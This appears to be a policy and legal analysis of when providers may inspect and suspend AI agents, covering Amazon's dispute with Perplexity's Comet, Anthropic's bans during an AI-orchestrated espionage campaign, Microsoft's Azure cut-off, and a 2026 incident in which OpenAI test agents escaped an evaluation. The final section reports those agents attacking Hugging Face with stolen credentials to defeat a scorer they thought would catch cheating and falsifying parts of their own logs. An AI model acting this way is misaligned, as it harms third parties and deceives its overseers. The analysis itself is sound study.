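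McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. The judges worried that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary shoppers could be criminally liable for using an agent. On the public interest, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith's view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

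The point about tools adds little to this reasoning, since Power Ventures' software was also a tool. The cases differ in whose computer made the connection. Power's own machines logged in to Facebook, while Comet's users connect from their own computers. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers, the shopper could type the same request and get the same pushchair, but Perplexity would be much closer to Power's position. Who makes the decisions also matters little under this test, even though a shopper may type one sentence and instructions from Perplexity's servers then determine every click.

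The panel said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and was ruling only on access under the CFAA, on the facts before it. Rijo's subheading that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar" goes well beyond that ruling. A court could still reach a different result for an agent that logs in from its maker's servers.

On 10 September the full Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, and the case is now back in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of making a statement to the appeal court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was that those servers never contact Amazon's, Amazon is disputing the fact on which the whole ruling depends.

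### Breach of Amazon's terms

In its original complaint, Amazon cited its Conditions of Use to show that Comet had no permission to enter, but did not sue for breach of them. Constantin describes the amended complaint as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeal court had left that option open, saying in a footnote that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users".

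The last three words of that footnote are a problem for Amazon because the people who agreed to the terms are its shoppers. A shopper who uses an agent that the terms forbid is in breach, and Amazon can close the account or, in theory, sue. Neither option is attractive, because Amazon wants to keep selling to that person and a lawsuit over one purchase would cost far more than it could recover.

To win a breach of contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms. The accounts that Perplexity ran for "Buy with Pro" in 2024 might help show this, though it is less clear that accepting the terms for those accounts would govern what customers later did with a browser. Amazon could instead argue that Perplexity knowingly led its users to break their agreements, which is a tort (a civil wrong separate from breach of contract). The Ninth Circuit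 expressly left tort claims undecided.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out in his comments on McCarthy's post that clearing the software company may leave its users exposed. If websites can make using an agent a breach of contract, people would have to read the terms of every site they visit to know whether their browser is allowed there. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't back them. He thinks site owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need.

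So a customer's permission is currently enough to defeat a hacking claim against the maker of an agent that runs on the customer's own machine. But the ruling doesn't require Amazon to give Comet access to its site, and Amazon can still change its terms and rebuild its barrier.

### What a technical block is worth in law

Amazon needed nobody's approval to block Perplexity's agent in August 2025, because it decides which requests its servers answer, a form of what lawyers call self-help. When Perplexity got around the block, Amazon wanted a court to order Perplexity to stop, but a court will do that only if the visitor has violated a legal right. American courts have disagreed for about 25 years over whether ignoring a block violates such a right.

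*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000) concerned a site that compared auctions. Its programs queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, up to 1.5% of all the requests eBay received, by eBay's estimate. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued through others. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop its automated copying. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with another person's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. The load was small, but he reasoned that if he allowed it, other sites would do the same and together they could slow eBay down.

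The California Supreme Court narrowed that tort in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had six times emailed criticism of the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and had evaded Intel's attempts to block him. The court ruled against Intel by four votes to three. The majority held that an electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages the computer system or impairs how it works, and Hamidi's emails had done neither. Intel's spending on blocking him did not count as an injury either, because any owner could then establish an injury just by spending money to block messages.

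After *Hamidi*, Amazon would have difficulty proving trespass. Comet's page requests come from shoppers' own computers and probably burden Amazon little more than the shoppers' own browsing would. Amazon could use the argument from eBay's case and say that millions of agents, each comparing hundreds of products, would be a real load, but it would need evidence of that. Its costs in tracking Comet and building the barrier would not be enough to prove trespass. The CFAA is more lenient about such costs, and Amazon met its $5,000 loss requirement in the district court.

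For a time, *hiQ v. LinkedIn* was the most serious defeat for self-help. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which workers might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked it. hiQ sued first, and the judge ordered LinkedIn to remove the blocks while the case went on. The blocks threatened to destroy hiQ's business, and he saw a serious question whether LinkedIn was using them to limit competition, which California's unfair-competition law might forbid. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019 and, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, again in April 2022. The appeal judges relied on a different ground, that LinkedIn might be unlawfully interfering with hiQ's contracts with its clients. They also reasoned that anyone may look at a public web page, so doing so probably requires no authorisation that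 LinkedIn could withdraw.

hiQ later lost, however. In November 2022 the district court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement, which it had accepted, by scraping profiles and by using people who set up fake accounts. The court left some of hiQ's defences for trial. The two sides settled in December with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its scraping. hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA for reaching password-protected pages through the fake accounts. Because the parties agreed to this outcome, it is weak precedent. Still, LinkedIn used its contract to get an end to hiQ's scraping, which its block and its first hacking arguments had failed to secure, and Amazon's amended complaint seems to take the same approach.

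Unlike hiQ, Comet goes behind a login, where Amazon's permission plainly matters. That favours Amazon, but Comet uses the genuine account of a customer who asked it to, which favours Perplexity. A block also carries little weight on its own, even under *Power Ventures*, the best case for platforms. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that getting round a blocked internet address would not be unauthorised use without something more, because the visitor might not know about the block. Power Ventures did know, because Facebook had sent it a letter.

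### Advertising and Amazon's own agents

Perplexity says Amazon is really protecting its advertising business. Sellers pay Amazon to place their products where shoppers will notice them, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025 at roughly $68.6 billion. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs". An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable pushchair bypasses the paid placements, which is bad for Amazon's advertising business even if the agent buys from Amazon every time.

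Amazon also runs competing agents. In May 2026 it replaced its shopping assistant, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping and put the new tool in its search bar. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes another agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases from other retailers within Amazon's app. By the standard Amazon applies to Perplexity, those retailers should be free to block "Buy for Me".

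The security worries about Comet were real, and Amazon had asked for disclosure long before it sued. But its treatment of other companies suggests that disclosure would not have been enough. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon used its robots.txt file, a public list of instructions that bots can ignore, to tell two OpenAI bots to stay out. The file lists bots by name, so it affects only those that identify themselves. One of the two fetches live information to answer people's questions, which doesn't require anyone's Amazon password, so security is a weak explanation for excluding it and a commercial motive is easy to see.

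In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use such details without seeing them. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Amazon said more broadly that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps should with restaurants. This comparison favors Amazon a little, because a restaurant that refuses a delivery app rarely runs a rival app of its own, and few restaurants have Amazon's market share.

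A commercial motive does not by itself make a block unlawful. With narrow exceptions, American competition law lets even a dominant firm choose whom it deals with, so an excluded rival would have to prove much more than that Amazon benefits from excluding it. A platform with one good security reason can therefore easily exclude competitors along with dangerous agents. A better test of its motive would be whether it admits an outside agent that meets the security standards it sets for its own agents. Amazon has signalled that it may work with outside agents in future, which would let others apply that test.

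### If agents had to identify themselves

Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves is a term in a contract with shoppers. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions and so has nothing separate to declare. A legal duty on the agent's maker to disclose the agent would settle that argument and give Amazon a claim against Perplexity that did not depend on who "accessed" what.

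Identification would also make more precise suspensions possible. Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example has a second agent, which orders stock through the company's account on a marketplace, and one night it orders 900 pallets of printer paper. If the marketplace cannot tell the agent from the wholesaler's staff, it has to freeze the whole account or let the orders through. If the agent announces itself, the marketplace can refuse the agent and let the staff go on buying. It could also compare the agents of different makers and find out which ones make such mistakes. (Proving that an agent is what it says it is would be a separate technical problem.)

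But the same label would let a marketplace easily turn away every agent except its own, without having to detect them. Perplexity had a reason to hide Comet, because Amazon had made clear before Comet appeared that Perplexity's agents were not welcome without a deal. A duty on agents to identify themselves would therefore shift power to platforms unless platforms had to give a specific reason for refusing an agent, such as a security flaw or a run of bad orders. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its agents and respect whatever Amazon then decided, but did not offer to limit its grounds for refusing them.

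## What a provider may look at before it suspends: Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025

A contract may let a provider suspend a customer on a reasonable belief without specifying what the provider may read to form that belief. In September 2025, Anthropic read what a group of customers had asked its coding agent to do and what the agent had done in response. The same month, Microsoft relied on its own financial records, documents and emails, and did not read its customer's files.

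### Anthropic bans the accounts behind a spying campaign

In mid-September Anthropic detected that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the most important steps. It attributes the campaign, which it made public in November, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

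The investigation ran for ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, told Congress in December that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The last of the accounts could therefore have stayed open for about 24 days after that attack. At its peak, the campaign sent several requests a second.

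Graham said that one of Anthropic's automated detection systems had triggered the human investigation. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so human investigators had to compare many requests from many accounts, and they used Claude to help review the data. If Anthropic had looked only at the flagged request, it would have had a weak case for banning anyone.

Anthropic notified the authorities, affected organisations "as appropriate", and industry partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. These notices may have mattered more than the bans for organisations that the group had already broken into. A ban ends access to Claude, but the group seems to have passed some of its access to victims' systems to other teams, and Anthropic could not shut those teams out.

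Anthropic did not need to know who the attackers were to ban them, since its usage policy forbids this kind of hacking whoever does it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists attribution as a separate step, taken "where the evidence allows". Part of the evidence here came from usage logs. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the threat intelligence team, says the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also mentions overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, and evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. Naming the wrong country would be a serious diplomatic error, but the bans would still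 have been justified.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations could not work out whether the same group had attacked them too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

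Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps them, but not a victim that has no such agreement and that Anthropic failed to identify. The critics mostly asked how new the campaign was and how others could defend themselves. None of those quoted here suggested that the banned customers were innocent, but they had no way to check, because Anthropic has not published the logs it based the bans on.

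Anthropic has since become somewhat more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage case. It also describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a program call a model on a customer's account, and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

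The prompts sent with that key were good evidence of a crime, but the customer who held the account was a victim. Cancelling the key would have stopped the thieves, while banning the account would also have stopped any agents the customer was running. To tell a thief from the customer, a provider has to look at more than the prompts, for instance at whether the requests come from an unfamiliar address or suddenly differ from earlier ones.

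In another analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. This suggests that Anthropic banned some of the other accounts with less detailed records, although a provider can often tell that a customer broke the rules without being able to reconstruct how.

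### Microsoft disables part of a ministry's services

Microsoft's case began with press coverage. SecurityWeek carried an Associated Press report that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile information gathered through mass surveillance. The report linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit. In May 2025 Microsoft said an internal review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, a narrower question than whether the military had used Azure for mass surveillance.

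On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibit such use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

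Smith said that Microsoft does not read customers' content in this type of investigation, so the reviewers used only financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These contained evidence of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and of its use of AI services. Both were consistent with the Guardian's account, but the amount of storage a customer uses doesn't show what it is storing. Smith acknowledged that the review was helped by information from the Guardian's sources that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore relied partly on a newspaper for the kind of evidence that Anthropic had found in its own logs.

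#### The terms and the extent of the cut-off

The terms were Microsoft's Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for business customers of its AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, they prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilian populations. Microsoft said publicly only that it had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. But according to sources cited in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), it told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not published any reply.

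Microsoft cut off specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. This was far narrower than AWS's suspension of Parler. The ministry remained a customer for other products, including some for security and military purposes, as Amnesty International noted. Because the ministry's services were already divided into separate subscriptions, Microsoft could suspend some and leave others running without reading the ministry's content, but it could not separate lawful from unlawful use within a subscription.

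Most of the material Microsoft objected to may have left its servers by the time it acted. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduces part of the Guardian's report, says Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. The suspension came seven weeks after the article, so the unit probably lost some tools and a convenient place to store data but kept the recordings.

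#### What followed in 2026

In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office had left after an investigation into the office's work with the ministry. Microsoft put Microsoft France in charge of the office. A review of business records depends on what employees wrote down, so it is less reliable if those employees are close to the customer.

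Microsoft then declared the matter closed, and Covington's factual findings did not change. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that nobody had examined the contents of the stored data. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported on 5 June that Microsoft would tighten its procedures. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, a review of how it handles security clearances abroad, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff, and better ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. None of these steps involves opening a customer's files.

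Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, concludes more broadly from the case that private companies can now use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Smith instead described the suspension as an ordinary business decision about what to sell. A host that sells services to an intelligence agency has more influence over the agency than most of its other suppliers do, but it may know very little about the work it is influencing.

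### What each kind of provider can observe

Anthropic and Microsoft followed different policies, but they also played different roles. A model must receive a prompt to answer it, so a model provider routinely handles readable content, while a host can run a server for years without opening a file on it. A compute provider, which rents out processors for training or running models, is often the same firm as the host, but its records in that role are mostly about machines.

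| | Ordinarily observes | Ordinarily does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, the tool actions the model requests, timing, account details | What the customer's program does afterwards, or asks of another company's model |
| Host | Network traffic, storage used, bills, sign-ins | The contents of files, memory and encrypted messages |
| Compute provider | Customer identity, hardware rented, hours used, power consumption, how busy the chips are | Code, data, and which model is running |

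The model provider also has incomplete information. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude and would not have known if they had also been using another model.

#### Compute providers and Heim's proposal

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the main early case for giving compute providers a role in AI regulation. It proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and, in some cases, cut customers off. The proposal was built around President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the paper's analysis of what providers can see is still useful.

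Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and read their privacy policies. They found that the firms already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a determined customer can fake. Billing data is harder to falsify, because the provider knows which machines it rented out and for how long. Power use and traffic between machines can suggest what type of work is running. In one study they cite, a classifier was 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

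They rated cutting off an account as "highly feasible". At the time, a provider could not cut off just one dangerous model, such as one that spreads like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data. A compute provider that declines to look therefore has to shut down the whole account or leave the model running.

The paper's methods are poorly suited to most agents. Heim and colleagues wanted to find training runs on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The wholesaler's invoicing agent trains nothing and calls another company's model, so monitoring its power use would not help detect false invoices. If the wholesaler instead ran a freely downloadable model on rented chips, no separate model provider would read the prompts. The compute provider would be the only supplier able to look, and it would see only that the chips were busy.

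Newer technology could further limit what a host can see. The memory-protecting hardware that Bodea and colleagues describe shields an honest customer from a snooping host, but it also shields a fraudster. Their design also supervises and records the agent's contacts with outside tools. If a customer agreed to share these records, a host could check which service the agent had contacted without seeing everything in the agent's memory.

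### When American law lets a provider look and tell

The main statute in the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, makes it an offence to break into stored communications but exempts conduct that the service's provider authorises. The Act therefore does little to stop a host from reading files on its own servers. The restraint Microsoft described came from its own commitments to customers.

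The Act is much stricter about what a provider may tell others. A provider that serves the public generally may not disclose the contents of customers' communications, or give the government other customer records, such as names and sign-in times, unless an exception applies. It may give those other records to private parties, so one AI company can more easily warn another about a suspicious internet address than send it a customer's prompts.

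Under one exception, a provider may give content or records to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider makes this judgement itself, without a court, and the Act does not require it to disclose. If an agent were tampering with a hospital's ventilators, the model provider could send the prompts to the police immediately. False invoices would not qualify, and most espionage probably wouldn't either.

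Other exceptions allow disclosure with the customer's consent, or where it is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A model provider may be able to rely on one of these when it reports misuse of its service. It may also argue that the Act's rule on content does not cover it, because the rule protects data that customers hand over for storage or processing only if the provider has no authority to access the data for any service other than these. Courts have not settled how this applies to prompts, or whether a provider that reserves a right to read them must still keep them secret.

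A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or with the government. At the hearing where Graham testified, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the law would expire the following month and asked for a ten-year extension. A provider has to check whether the law is in force before relying on it.

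#### Private searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by a company that looks through its own systems for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called the authorities. The Supreme Court held that federal agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen, a rule known as the private-search doctrine.

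Automated scanning makes the doctrine harder to apply. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched email attachments to known images of child abuse, and Google reported them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open the attachments because no Google employee had opened them first. Two other federal appeal courts had allowed police to open files without a warrant after similar matches. The argument for a warrant should be stronger with an AI agent, because a classifier that flags a prompt as possible hacking is only making an estimate, whereas Google's software recognised copies of specific known images.

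The police are in a stronger legal position if an Anthropic investigator reads the prompts and passes them on. But if the police asked Anthropic to keep reading an account for them, a court could treat the company as an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment's limits would apply. Foreign spies working from abroad would have little success invoking those limits, because the amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States. The doctrine affects what the police may do with the evidence, but it does not stop a provider from suspending an account because of an alarm that nobody has checked.

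### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what a provider may look at. It applies to information about identifiable people, such as the names on the wholesaler's invoices, and gives little protection to information that is only about a company. It can also cover people who live outside the EU if the firm processing the data is established there. It may therefore cover recordings of people in Gaza that are stored on a server in the Netherlands.

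A host normally handles such data on its customer's instructions. If it opens the files to decide whether to suspend the customer, it is acting for its own purpose, and the GDPR will probably require it to have its own legal basis. The most likely basis is a "legitimate interest", which the regulation recognises for network security. The host must need the data for that purpose, and its interest must outweigh those of the people concerned. If a recipient sends the host a copy of a false demand, the host could probably justify checking that afternoon's outgoing invoices, but would have trouble justifying a search through ten years of correspondence. If the copy is sufficient proof, the host may not need to open any files.

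The GDPR also requires a host to tell its customer if it thinks an instruction would break data protection law, but a host that never looks at what its customer is doing will seldom have reason to think so.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals a protection that the suspension clauses lack. They can object to a decision made purely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can still demand that a human reconsider it. A freelance developer who loses their income because of an alarm that nobody checked would have a reasonable claim to this protection. A company such as the wholesaler would not, because the right belongs to individuals.

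The GDPR separately restricts sending the evidence to a foreign government. An order from an American court or agency is not sufficient by itself. The transfer needs a basis in an international agreement or another ground the GDPR allows for transfers outside the EU, such as important reasons of public interest. A provider might therefore be free to suspend an account quickly but need legal advice before it sends the evidence to the American government.

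### Contracts that promise to keep nothing

Some customers negotiate a promise that the model provider will not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. Hospitals and law firms have good reason to ask for this. In 2025 OpenAI ordinarily kept business customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could have theirs excluded.

A provider that doesn't store prompts can still scan each request as it arrives and record that an alert went off, but it can't go back to see what led up to the alert. That history mattered in Anthropic's investigation because the activity began up to two weeks before anyone detected it and individual requests looked harmless. Without stored prompts, the investigators would have had to wait for new ones or ban accounts based on a few alerts.

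A no-retention contract can also hurt an innocent customer. If a classifier mistakes a security firm's authorised test for an attack, the earlier prompts might show that the firm had its client's permission, but the provider won't have kept them. The firm therefore needs to keep its own logs.

### Less inspection, cruder suspension

A provider that does not look at customers' files has to act on weaker evidence, so it will more often suspend the wrong customer or shut down more than it needs to. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, 20 of whom run harmful agents. Its traffic alarm flags all 20, but also 1% of the rest, about 1,000 innocent customers. If the host suspends everyone flagged, about 98% of its suspensions are mistakes. If its staff open the flagged accounts first, they can avoid most of those mistakes, but they will have read the private files of those 1,000 customers.

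For most of those customers, a brief look by a trained employee would do less damage than losing a server for a week. A law firm or a newspaper might reasonably prefer to lose the server, because once a stranger has read its clients' or sources' information, that can't be undone. Customers singled out by a government could have more to fear, since officials can easily question a company that routinely reads files.

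Microsoft's case shows that a provider can act fairly narrowly without reading content. But Microsoft had help from journalists, who had spent months on the story and had learned from insiders what the storage contained. The wholesaler's host would not have such help, because nobody is likely to investigate a few hundred false invoices that way. Avoiding the content also means that, when a complaint is true, the harm continues while the provider looks for evidence elsewhere.

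Anthropic's approach led to decisions based on better evidence. An AI company can hardly avoid handling its customers' prompts, but it can limit how many of them its staff read. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses Claude to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see broad patterns before any individual's words. Anthropic said Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had broken its rules. This reduces human reading, but software still processes every conversation it groups, and Clio works only on conversations that the provider has kept.

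A host's least intrusive first step is usually to ask the customer for the relevant records. The wholesaler's host could pause the invoicing program for a few hours and request the orders behind ten disputed invoices. An honest wholesaler can supply them without opening the rest of its files, and may discover its corrupt ledger while looking. If the wholesaler is dishonest and forges the orders, the host can check them with the recipients who complained.

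This kind of pause should be short, and a person should review it, because the host is acting before it knows much. If nobody knows whose agent it is, the host can't ask a customer about it.

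## Stopping an agent whose owner is unknown: the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to stop a large group of agents without knowing whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and did not realise the agents had got out of the test. Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion by 16 July, but OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until 20 July.

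### Who noticed what, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. By then, the agents had spread through several groups of its servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company still did not know which AI model the agents were using. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved.

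The dates on OpenAI's side come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees a test agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but the on-call team sees no need to stop it | |
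| 5 July | After an outage, staff take a compromised internal server offline and revoke the agents' credentials; hacking tests resume on 7 July | |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices that agents are attacking Hugging Face | Agents get into production servers and copy some private data |
| 13–16 July | | Staff detect the intrusion, remove the agents and announce what happened |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
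| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Confirms that the credentials match its own investigation |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The alert on 19 July concerned odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had been keeping in an account on another company's storage service. It warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been in contact since 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking only as a possible victim.

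In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They then blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July they believed they had shut down everything that used the model family responsible. On 29 July, nine days after they started, they found one more version still running, even though OpenAI owned the agents, the models and the machines.

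Hugging Face's defence may also deserve a little less credit than it first appears to. Many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack slowed sharply afterwards. Outside investigators could not determine why the runs ended early, but nobody at OpenAI had stopped them because of the attack.

### What the August reports corrected

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Two independent groups that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce the codes within hours of finding one another. They attacked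 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they thought it would disqualify them for cheating.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's version of the scorer made no such check. About 700 agents took part in an attack whose main purpose was to defeat this nonexistent check. An investigator who tried to identify the attacker by asking who would benefit would have failed.

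The announcement had also named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, but did not give each model's share of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary of the full report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

The third correction concerned OpenAI's vigilance. The July announcement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several earlier signs, and OpenAI now accepts that some of them should have led to a faster response. For the most serious alerts, its staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish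 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under that rule, the on-call team on 27 June might well have had to stop the test. The rule is a sensible default for a company's own experiments, where a needless pause wastes some of the company's time and money. A host that applied it to paying customers would shut down many innocent businesses, since half an hour is rarely enough to clear a customer of suspicion.

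The outside investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope, excluded its own response from the inquiry and could redact non-public information. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. Forlini (2026) also points out, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

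The logs were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but a provider that uses an agent's own log to decide whom to suspend should compare it with records the agent can't alter.

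### Four questions about one agent

To attribute an agent's action, a provider may have to establish which process acted, which account paid for it, who deployed it, and who is responsible. For the wholesaler's invoicing agent, the answer to the last three questions is usually the wholesaler. In the Hugging Face case, those three answers all differed.

Hugging Face could identify the processes from its own records, which listed more than 17,000 actions, but the accounts were misleading because they belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents used credentials that other people had accidentally left exposed on the internet, including 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face itself was paying for the servers on which much of the attack ran. OpenAI was paying for the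 models, but Hugging Face's bills would not have shown that.

The deployer was OpenAI, whose researchers had started the tests, but responsibility is harder to settle. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly accepted that its models were to blame, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by the company. Alabama has nevertheless opened an official investigation, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The federal hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity requires intentional access, and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended any. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would be useful evidence for it.

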